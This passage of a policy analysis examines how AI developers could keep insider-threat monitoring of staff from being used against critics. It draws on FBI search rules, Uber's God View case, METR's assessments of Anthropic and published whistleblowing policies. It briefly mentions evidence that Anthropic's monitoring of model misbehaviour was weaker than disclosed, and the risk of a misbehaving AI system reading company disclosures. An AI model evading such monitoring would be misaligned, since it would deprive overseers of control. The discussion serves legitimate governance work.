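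The controls may also have discouraged proper searches. Several FBI and Justice Department officials feared that staff were missing threats, and some employees spoke of "FISA jail" for people who broke the rules. None of the interviewed staff who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied the reasons for the decline in searches. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be an analyst who ignores a suspicious late-night download to avoid the paperwork. Since June 2023, one FBI office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search, including those about foreigners. Its lawyers did not find the work unreasonable, and its agents liked having a record that protected them. Approval of the most sensitive searches sometimes took weeks or months.

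Finally, those in charge can weaken the oversight itself. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the bureau would merge it into another division and abolish its director's post, and the director resigned the next month. The legal duty to audit every search about an American ended by April 2026 at the latest. Section 702 expired that June after Congress failed to act, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under a certification that a court approved in March. Congress had not settled the renewal by mid-November. A developer's board could make its controls more durable by writing the reviewer's budget and the share of searches to be reviewed into a contract that management can't change alone.

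### Uber's abandoned monitoring

Uber announced that it was checking how its staff used customer data, then largely stopped doing so. In November 2014 the press reported that employees could follow customers' trips with a tool known as God View, and that an executive had suggested hiring researchers to look into the private lives of journalists who criticised the company. Uber replied that its policy forbade staff to look up riders without a business reason and that specialists continuously monitored staff access.

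The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disputed this in a complaint announced in August 2017. It alleged that Uber introduced automated monitoring in December 2014, did not design or staff it for a company of its size, and abandoned it less than a year later. The FTC also alleged that Uber did not promptly follow up alerts about possible misuse from about August 2015 to May 2016. For roughly the first six months of that period, by the FTC's account, Uber monitored only access to the accounts of selected high-profile users, such as its executives, and looked into access to other accounts only if an employee reported a colleague.

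Uber had therefore dropped the protection for nearly everyone except its leaders. An AI developer could do the same by reviewing every search of its directors' records but few searches of its researchers' records. The complaint gives no estimate of how much misuse Uber missed. Uber settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years.

An assessment every two years could find that a company had stopped reading its alerts, but too late to help a critic it had already dismissed. A log deters people only if they expect somebody to read it soon. An outside reviewer could test how quickly that happens by having an analyst run an obviously improper search, without warning the security team, and timing how long it takes for anyone to ask about it.

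## Can boards, auditors and inspectors be independent of the leadership?

The specimen rule, the split key and the outside copy of the access log all depend on a reviewer whom executives cannot direct or remove. Such a reviewer is hard to find, because a company's leaders usually choose its reviewers, pay them or control what they see. AI developers have set up several bodies to oversee the risks of their models, but no leading developer has announced one that reviews searches of its staff's records. The evidence on whether reviewers can be independent therefore comes from the oversight of models, company law and the US government's watchdogs.

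### Tests of independence

Reviewers' independence depends on who appoints, pays and can remove them, what they can see without asking, whom they can tell, and whether they can stop an action. A weakness in just one of these can make a review fail. An executive who can't dismiss reviewers may still be able to cut their budget. Reviewers who have to request each file will ask only about searches they already suspect, and their requests warn the people under review. Reviewers who report only to the chief executive are useless if the chief executive ordered the search, and those who can't stop an action may finish their inquiry after an employee who criticized the leadership has lost her job.

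The table applies these tests to the usual forms of review at a US company.

| Reviewer | Who appoints, pays and can remove it | What it may see without asking | Whom it may tell | Whether it can stop an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | The full board appoints and removes members; the company pays them | Directors may inspect company records, but mostly read what managers send | The rest of the board, rarely anyone outside | Yes, if the board has given it that power |
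| External auditor | Managers or a board committee | What the contract lists | The client, and the public if the contract allows | No, but it can refuse to approve the controls |
| Ombudsman | Usually the company, sometimes for a fixed term | What the charter lists | Whomever the charter names | Seldom |
| Outside counsel | Whoever hires the firm | What the client hands over | The client, with few exceptions | No |
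| Government inspector | The government | What a statute or court order allows | Its agency, prosecutors, sometimes legislators | Sometimes, often only after a hearing |

Outside counsel may be the worst choice of investigator for an employee who criticizes the leadership, although companies often describe such investigations as independent. The law firm's client is the company. Before an interview, the firm's lawyers normally warn the employee that they don't represent her and that the company may disclose what she tells them. If the chief executive's office hired the firm, the employee is in effect talking to the chief executive's lawyers. A board committee can avoid part of this problem by hiring its own firm.

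Financial auditing offers a precedent for separating auditors from the managers they check. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen a lot of business. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made independent directors at listed companies responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It also barred auditors from selling the same client many other services, and required a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting. The act covers a company's accounts, not its monitoring of staff, but an AI developer could copy the arrangement for its insider-threat program.

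Government inspectors are the most independent in appointment and pay, because a chief executive controls neither. But no US agency routinely checks whether private employers use monitoring data against critics, so an inspector would probably come only after a complaint.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI set up its safety and security committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The same four people were on the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

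Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's own board but may attend that board's meetings and read the materials its directors receive.

The committee therefore does fairly well on what it may see and what it can stop, though its published powers don't let it block a search of an employee's records or reverse a suspension. Its remit includes security, so it could reasonably ask how OpenAI runs its insider-threat program. It does less well on appointment, because the foundation's board chooses the members and Altman had a seat on that board after the restructuring. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be reviewing a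 chief executive they regularly make decisions with. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders can't judge how it uses its powers.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was announced in September 2023, can choose and remove some of the company's directors, but the trust doesn't review the company's conduct itself. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The share of directors they choose was designed to grow into a majority, and it did so in April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other directors at the time were Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. The trustees included Neil Buddy Shah, who ran a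 global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who ran a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

The trustees choose their own successors, so Amodei cannot replace one who displeases him, which gives them more protection than most company directors have. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees also act through the board. If a chief executive misused monitoring data, they could replace directors until the board was willing to confront him, but the search of that data would have ended long before then.

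### Directors against a chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. No investor could outvote them, and a law firm later concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

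The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive but could not sustain the decision once most of the staff and the main investor opposed it. A reviewer who reports to a board depends on how much the directors are willing to risk, whatever the bylaws allow. Directors who remember 2023 may hesitate to confront a popular leader over the treatment of one researcher.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

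On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

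The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

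The accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, a gap Desai (2026) criticizes in *Schellman CEO*. An assessment firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but her criticism is correct. Measured against the tests above, the accord names the reviewers but largely leaves their appointment, pay, access and removal to the companies.

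### Extending the accord to staff monitoring

The accord covers risks from models, but its structure could also cover the monitoring of staff, because both involve powerful systems run by people with reasons to play down problems. The companies will be hiring auditors and convening committees anyway, so widening their remit would cost less than setting up separate oversight.

| Layer | What it would do for staff monitoring | What the companies would have to add |
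|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Require a case, a reason and a second approver for each search | A list of forbidden searches, including any search for the author of a complaint |
| Internal team | Compare searches with case files and test for searches that leave no record | A manager who doesn't answer to the head of security |
| External auditor | Check whether employees who complained later faced searches, suspension or dismissal | Direct access to the access log and personnel decisions, and private interviews with staff |
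| Board committee | Receive reports on searches of critics and on requests that staff refused | Exclusion of anyone accused, a direct channel for employees, and power to halt a search |

The additions to the bottom layer matter most. A chief executive may want to know about a dangerous model as much as the directors do, but if he has ordered an improper search, he wants to keep the directors from finding out. The accord's committee receives reports from internal teams and auditors but not from employees, so someone who believed that her director was searching her messages could not report it to the committee. A channel to directors is also of little use if managers can punish people for using it. Aschenbrenner says he received a warning from human resources after he sent his memo to OpenAI board members.

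Staff monitoring is in one respect easier to audit than model risk, because the facts are simpler to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control. An auditor of searches can use the log to check whether a search had an open case, when the case began and who approved it, and can use personnel files to check what happened to the employee afterwards. Motive is harder to establish, but auditors in other fields deal with that problem too.

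Auditing staff monitoring would require different skills from auditing models. A team that can tell whether a model helps with bioweapons may know nothing about employment law or how managers build a pretext. Companies could hire a separate firm for staff monitoring and have both auditors report to the same committee. This would also avoid giving the model auditors a reason to read developers' personnel files.

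### METR's access to Anthropic

Security staff may doubt that an outsider can review secret material without leaking it or ending up speaking for the company. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best available evidence on this, although it concerned models and the company's research, not searches of staff records.

METR's October review relied only on the internal version of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic asked for changes, and METR made minor ones without altering its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour was low, but found the report far from adequate to confidently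 rule out such misbehaviour. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The November assessment went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and that METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

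METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the assessment, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted information could help other developers speed up their work. The review with little access was thus published in full, while the one with extensive access lost much of its evidence. This is to be expected, since a reviewer who sees more secrets has more that the company can ask to withhold.

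The November assessment was still useful because METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers which findings depended on them. METR used those rights to contradict the company. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two in its public risk report, but considered a larger speed-up plausible in the private version. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

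An outside reviewer with the same rights could settle part of the disputes over dismissals at OpenAI. After reading the files, the reviewer could state publicly whether the search of an employee's records began before or after the complaint, and whether others who had shared similar documents kept their jobs. Neither statement would reveal what anyone had leaked. If the company insisted on withholding who had asked for the search, the reviewer could report that it had done so, and directors would know what to ask about.

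A reviewer who sees the underlying records can also correct the company's summary of them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low but called the company's evidence inadequate to show it. A summary of monitoring data could contain similar mistakes, such as counting a search with no recorded reason as proper.

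METR's eleven weeks come to about 137 working days. A company with 5,000 staff might open about 180 investigations in a year, and a reviewer who spent a day on each would need about 180 days, roughly a third more.

METR is less independent on some of the tests. Anthropic didn't pay it for the November work but supplied free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. METR is funded by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, but it needs companies to keep giving it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its reliance on good working relationships affected the project's design, including the option for companies to leave silently. A reviewer of staff monitoring could not offer that option, because a company would be most tempted to leave when the reviewer found a problem.

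Anthropic has since changed the terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy that announced a large commercial partnership with it in December 2025. Accenture may do the work well, but that partnership would raise serious questions under the US legal rule for financial auditors.

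Outside reviewers add some security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and called both incidents near-misses. Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading monitoring data on site and taking away only notes without names.

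### The dismissal of inspectors general

US inspectors general have much stronger formal protection than any reviewer at an AI developer. They can investigate the leaders of their own agencies, access agency records and report to Congress. A president who wants to remove one must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed, case-specific reasons.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. The emails dismissing them cited changing priorities, and Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons required by law. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services was among those dismissed. That office had investigated the Food and Drug Administration's surveillance of its own scientists a decade earlier.

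Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could then give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The law made dismissals slower and more embarrassing, but it did not limit the grounds for them.

Limiting the grounds for dismissal doesn't necessarily protect an official in time either. Trump also dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who led the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects federal whistleblowers. The law let the president remove the special counsel only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the dismissal email cited none of these grounds. A district judge ruled on 1 March 2025 that the dismissal was unlawful. Four days later an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the government appealed,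 and Dellinger dropped the case.

Both disputes depended partly on the president's constitutional control of the executive branch, which a chief executive does not have over a company's reviewer. A company can bind itself by contract more firmly than Congress can bind a president. But courts rarely order a private employer to keep someone on, and usually award money instead. A rich AI developer might gladly pay damages to remove a reviewer in the middle of an investigation, so protection from removal has to work without waiting for a court ruling.

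### When the chief executive is the person accused

The reporting line that does best on these tests runs from the security team to an outside ombudsman, from the ombudsman to directors who hold no executive post, and from there to a state attorney general if the directors fail to act. The ombudsman's office would work as follows, with illustrative numbers:

- Appointment. The non-executive directors choose the ombudsman. At Anthropic the trustees could do so, and at OpenAI the safety and security committee could, provided Altman had no vote. Anyone a complaint accuses takes no part.
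- Pay. The company commits the budget for five years in advance. The term is not renewable, so the ombudsman has no reason to please anyone near the end of it.
- Access. The ombudsman receives the outside copy of the access log, along with the refused requests, and can open case and personnel files without asking.
- Reporting. Findings go to the chair of the directors' committee, and never to the person accused. If the committee hasn't acted within 14 days, the ombudsman may take the file to the attorney general. The contract has to permit this even where no one has clearly broken the law.
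- Power to stop. The ombudsman can block a search at once, and can end a suspension that has lasted more than three days.
- Removal. The directors can dismiss the ombudsman only for misconduct or incapacity, with written reasons and 30 days' notice to the attorney general.

The split key could enforce the last of these. If every unmasking requires the ombudsman's part of the key, and the directors keep the sealed backup, a chief executive who locked the ombudsman out of the building would also lose the ability to unmask anyone. The inspectors general had no comparable mechanism, so after their dismissal the agencies they had been watching could carry on as before.

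Suppose the chief executive asks who wrote a memo about a failed safety test. The ombudsman sees the request within minutes, blocks it as a search for a critic, and tells the committee chair that the chief executive made it. The board doesn't have to dismiss the chief executive, or even meet, for the request to be stopped. Where works councils exist, they could strengthen the arrangement, for instance by approving the choice of ombudsman, since directors and staff are unlikely to favour the same pliable candidate.

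The main weakness of this arrangement is that it ultimately relies on directors who may not want to act. They hear about the company mainly from the chief executive, and they may think its value and its lead over competitors depend on him. The memo's author may also have accused the board of ignoring problems. The attorney general is a weak substitute, because much of what critics object to is legal, and much of what a company can do to them in return is legal too. In California and Delaware, the attorney general is also an elected politician with other priorities and possibly views on AI.

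The directors' reluctance does little harm to an anonymous author, because the ombudsman doesn't need their help to refuse to unmask the author. It matters much more for a critic whose name the chief executive already knows. He can move her to a dull project or leave her out of meetings without searching any records, and only the directors can make him stop.

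## Should monitoring policies be published?

An employee has to decide whether to write a critical memo before any ombudsman hears about it. She would want to know whether the company records her screen, whether it filters out messages to her lawyer, and who would have to approve a search for the memo's author. If the company keeps its monitoring policy secret, she can only guess, and a cautious person will assume the worst. A published policy would help her choose a safe channel and let her, her lawyer or a regulator hold the company to it.

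Security staff object to publishing monitoring policies because a thief could read them, learn which systems the company watches, and work out which it doesn't. How much this matters depends on what the policy includes.

Developers' whistleblowing policies are the closest public documents to a monitoring policy. They describe how staff can report a concern and what protection they can expect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

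OpenAI was the first leading developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, it did so after a public row over non-disclosure agreements that seemed to require staff to ask permission before reporting to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports.

In that version, OpenAI (2024) prohibited its personnel, including officers, from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through its Integrity Line. The ban was broad enough to cover searching device logs as well as questioning colleagues. But it protected only people who used the line, so it did not cover the author of an unsigned memo.

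On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one that leaves out the ban. The company now tells staff that it has "no way to access the metadata" of an anonymous report. This assurance covers the reporting system but not the logs on the employee's laptop or the office network, which could still identify her. OpenAI may have thought the assurance made the ban unnecessary, and the ban may survive in an internal handbook.

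Other parts of the new policy give critics some protection. OpenAI counts misuse of personnel data as misconduct, so a director who searched badge records to find a critic might be breaking the policy. When a staff member in one of the larger EU offices makes a report, the policy promises not to disclose their identity, or information that could reveal it, to anyone but authorised personnel unless the staff member consents or the law requires it. But the policy doesn't define misuse or limit the purposes for which security staff may search monitoring data.

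Some provisions could help a company build a case against a critic. Security is among the teams that may investigate a complaint, so the people who can search the logs may also learn what it was about. The policy also lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. The company could therefore have a reason to investigate colleagues who discussed a complaint on a private messaging app.

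OpenAI published both versions, so anyone can compare them. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had sent OpenAI comments on the first. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that the revision at least partly addresses 8 of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy. AIWI criticises the lack of figures on how staff use the system but does not mention the missing ban. Even expert readers can overlook a deleted sentence, so a company that revises its policy should mark the changes.

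Anthropic's published policy came later and covered less. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) recorded that Anthropic and xAI had whistleblowing policies but kept them private. Anthropic had described its technical protections for confidentiality to the institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, and said it would soon share more with the public (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025)). In December, it published a policy on reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risks from its models.

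According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic's published policy covers only some misconduct, and its policies for the rest were not yet public. Staff can report anonymously through a tool from the firm NAVEX. Reports go to the responsible scaling officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI calls a first among leading developers. AIWI's summary mentions no limit on using monitoring data to identify a reporter.

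As of late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies, according to AIWI. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he wouldn't name, had responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

### One company in sixteen

Developers have disclosed even less about their insider-threat programs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had shown publicly that they were keeping the promises they began making in 2023. The researchers split the promises into 30 items and gave a company one point for each item that its own public documents supported. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

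One item covered programs to detect insider threats. Only Anthropic got the point, for stating that it had one. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83 per cent, but got nothing for this item. On the wider promise to protect model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so OpenAI may well have had a program that it didn't describe. The scores also exclude anything the companies have disclosed since the end of 2024.

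Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about the security of the weights could undermine it. But every item was met by at least one company, so they infer that the others could disclose more without becoming less secure. For insider threats, this inference supports disclosing only that a program exists, which is how Anthropic earned its point. It doesn't show that a company could safely describe how its program works.

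### What employees know about their own policies

Koch described the early results of a survey of AI company staff in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. He said that 55 per cent of respondents worked at companies that claim to have whistleblowing policies but did not know the policies existed or where to find them. The vast majority had received no training on them. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

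He didn't say how many people had answered, and AIWI's *Publications* repeats another of the survey's results without a sample size. With 20 respondents, the true figure among similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent; with 200, it could be from about 48 to 62 per cent.

AIWI found its respondents through its own network and a public appeal. People interested in whistleblowing may know more about their company's policy than their colleagues do, in which case the survey understates the problem. They may also trust their company less. Monitoring can also distort such a survey, because the staff who fear it most are the least likely to answer. In a survey it is running with Coventry University, AIWI tells people on a work device to switch to a personal one.

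The respondents' comments explain why a policy on the company's intranet may not be enough. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one as saying of the whistleblowing procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when somebody took training on internal whistleblowing. Opening an intranet page can also leave a record of who read it and when. An employee can read a public page at home on her own phone, and an applicant can read it before accepting a job.

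An employee's safety from retaliation may depend on whether she first reports a concern inside or outside the company. According to AIWI, three-quarters of people with successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. But the first figure covers only successful cases, so the real ratio could be quite different. Neither figure comes from AI companies.

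### Does the case for secrecy cover the rules?

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* makes the most specific argument for secrecy. It recommends that developers describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious insider could exploit details of access criteria, monitoring and vetting. For the same reason, companies seldom publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. The annex would be separate from developers' reports on misbehaving AI, which are more suitable for a public summary. The guide also warns that a misbehaving AI system might read what a company discloses.

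Besides detection methods, the annex would explain how the company flags, reviews and responds to employees whose behaviour causes concern, and how many people it flagged. A company that followed this advice literally might keep its rules for protecting critics as secret as its alert settings. The guide doesn't discuss critics, so this effect may be unintended.

Whether secrecy is justified depends on what a thief could do with each piece of information.

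| Information | How it helps an honest employee | How it helps a thief | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of record the company keeps | She can choose a device or channel that it doesn't record | He learns of some gaps, though he could guess many of them | Public, in broad terms |
| Permitted and forbidden searches | She knows that nobody may look for a memo's author | Hardly at all | Public, in full |
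| Who approves a search | She can check whether the director she accuses has a say | He learns whom to deceive or recruit | Public by job title, without names |
| How long the company keeps records | She knows how soon to ask for evidence to be preserved | He learns how long to wait | Public as standard periods; extensions for open cases confidential |
| Protection for messages to lawyers | She can seek advice without exposing herself | He may try to send files that way | Public, but not the size limits |
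| Evidence needed to unmask someone | She knows that criticism alone is not enough | He can try to stay just below the threshold | General test public; exact threshold confidential |
| Volume of copying that triggers an alert | Very little | He can copy slightly less | Confidential |

The comparison with penetration tests works for the last row. A test report shows an attacker which weaknesses to exploit, whereas a ban on searching for critics creates no weakness for someone who wants to steal the weights. A thief who filed a complaint to protect himself would gain little under the specimen rule, because security staff could still suspend his access at once.

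Some technical controls could also be public. A thief who knows that a server releases only 400 kilobytes an hour still has to wait decades for a useful part of the model. A developer that relies on such limits loses less by publishing than one that relies on catching people by surprise.

A confidential report to a regulator wouldn't help an employee choose a channel, because she couldn't read it. The regulator might not notice mistreatment of critics either, because under the guide's proposal it would learn how many people were flagged but not how many of them had recently complained. A low number of flagged people could also mean that the detector misses most thieves, but the guide treats it as evidence of safety.

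### Evidence on notice and fear

Research on how people react to being watched offers some evidence on this question, though none of the main studies concerns AI developers. Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, covering more than 23,000 people, in a meta-analysis of employers' electronic monitoring of performance. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and it was associated with more stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively.

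This suggests that openness makes monitoring easier to accept. But employers who explain their monitoring may also treat their staff better in other ways, and the analysis mostly concerns productivity. It can't show whether a researcher who has read a monitoring policy is more willing to report a dangerous model, or whether a thief learns anything from the policy.

Jonathon Penney (2016) studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Visits fell by about a fifth or more. The most likely explanation is that some readers became afraid to look up lawful information. But they feared a government, and they lost little by not reading the articles. Staff at an AI developer already know that their employer logs what they do, so a published policy would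 shock them less. Traffic figures also can't show who stopped reading, or why.

In an experiment the same year, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the government might be monitoring their online activity, then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people who considered such surveillance justified less willing to express an opinion they thought others would reject. AI developers employ many people who accept the need for tight security, and these employees might be the first to stop speaking up. But the participants only said what they would do about a social media post, and no one's job, visa or shares depended on their answers.

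Penney and Stoycheff studied people who had learned about surveillance, but neither tested the effect of also learning about its limits. A company that published only a long list of what it records might therefore frighten its critics more than one that published nothing, although the second company's critics would be no safer.

Since October 2022, Ontario employers with 25 or more staff have needed a written policy stating whether they monitor employees electronically and, if so, how, in what circumstances, and what they may use the information for. They must give the policy to their staff but need not publish it. The law expressly leaves them free to use the information for purposes the policy doesn't list.

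An evaluation could compare employers just above and just below the threshold of 25 staff. This would show the effect of telling staff about monitoring without limiting how employers use the information they collect. But most of the companies compared would be small and of little interest to foreign spies, so the results would show much less about a developer with thousands of employees and a model that governments want to steal.

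A developer could get better evidence from its own staff. An outside survey firm could show a sample of employees the list of records the company keeps, show a random half of them the limits on searches as well, and then ask everyone how they would report a falsified safety test. The answers would measure intentions rather than behaviour, but they would at least show whether the limits reassure staff.

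### A two-part disclosure

A developer could divide its disclosure along the lines of the table. Anyone could read the public part, which would contain:

- Data types: the kinds of record the company collects, how long it normally keeps them, and which jobs come with heavier monitoring, such as screen recording.
- Permitted uses: the full text of the rules on searches, including the forbidden ones.
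- Approvers: the posts whose holders approve searches and unmaskings, and who takes over when a complaint accuses one of them.
- Earlier versions: every previous policy, with the changes marked.
- Yearly counts: how many searches and unmaskings took place, and how many requests the approvers refused.

The confidential part would go to the independent reviewer, the directors' committee and any regulator entitled to see it:

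- Detectors: the software, the signals it uses, and the results of tests with volunteers who play thieves and critics.
- Thresholds: the volumes, scores and combinations of events that trigger an alert or justify an unmasking.
- Current cases: who is under investigation, and any covert operation.

The reviewer would check the confidential detection methods against the public rules. If the rules forbid using complaints in risk scores, for example, the reviewer can inspect the detector's inputs and state publicly whether the detector complies, without naming the other signals it uses.

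Much of the public part would reveal nothing new to an employee planning a theft. California law already requires large employers to tell their staff which categories of personal information they collect, why, and how long they keep it, though an employer can describe the purposes broadly. The yearly counts also have precedents. AIWI reports that more than half of about 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. US intelligence agencies publish yearly totals of their searches about Americans, although they face the same foreign spies as AI developers.

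Publishing a rule does not by itself make it binding. AIWI warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that American employment contracts often disclaim such rights. A developer could put the rules in its employment contracts. It could also put them in its safety framework under SB 53, since employees may report breaches of that framework, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

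### A specimen of the yearly counts

The figures below are invented. They describe one year at a developer with 5,000 staff, 100 of whom raised a concern under their own names.

| Count (invented figures) | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases opened | 180 |
| Requests to search employees' records | 240 |
| Requests refused | 19 |
| Refusals because the purpose was forbidden | 4 |
| Searches carried out | 221 |
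| Employees whose records analysts searched | 150 |
| Searched employees who had raised a concern that year before the search | 9 |
| Requests to unmask an employee | 38 |
| Unmaskings refused | 7 |
| Unmaskings carried out | 31 |
| Suspensions lasting more than three days | 5 |
| Searches that the reviewer later found improper | 3 |

The company should count the people searched as well as the searches, because one request can cover hundreds of people, as the FBI's batches did. The reviewer should compile the figures, since the security team has an interest in how they look. For the row on employees who had raised a concern, software could compare the codes of the people searched with the list of named complainants and give the reviewer only the number of matches.

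That row is the most useful to a critic. The 100 complainants are 2 per cent of the staff, so if complaints had nothing to do with searches, about 3 of the 150 people searched would be complainants. Nine or more would turn up by chance less than once in 200 years. The explanation could still be innocent, because a critic's own research can set off alerts. The figure gives directors a reason to read the nine files and staff a reason to ask what the directors found.

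The four refusals for a forbidden purpose mean that somebody asked for a search the rules don't allow, such as one to identify who wrote a memo. The directors should learn who asked. A zero in that row would be harder to interpret. It could mean that nobody tried, that the approver never refused anybody, or that an executive asked an analyst directly and the request was never logged.

Published figures can reveal people's identities when the numbers are small. If a start-up with 40 staff reported a single unmasking, colleagues might guess whom the company had identified, and a spy under investigation might realise that he was the person. A small developer could publish combined totals for three years, and any developer could wait several months after the year's end before publishing and leave out figures for individual teams.
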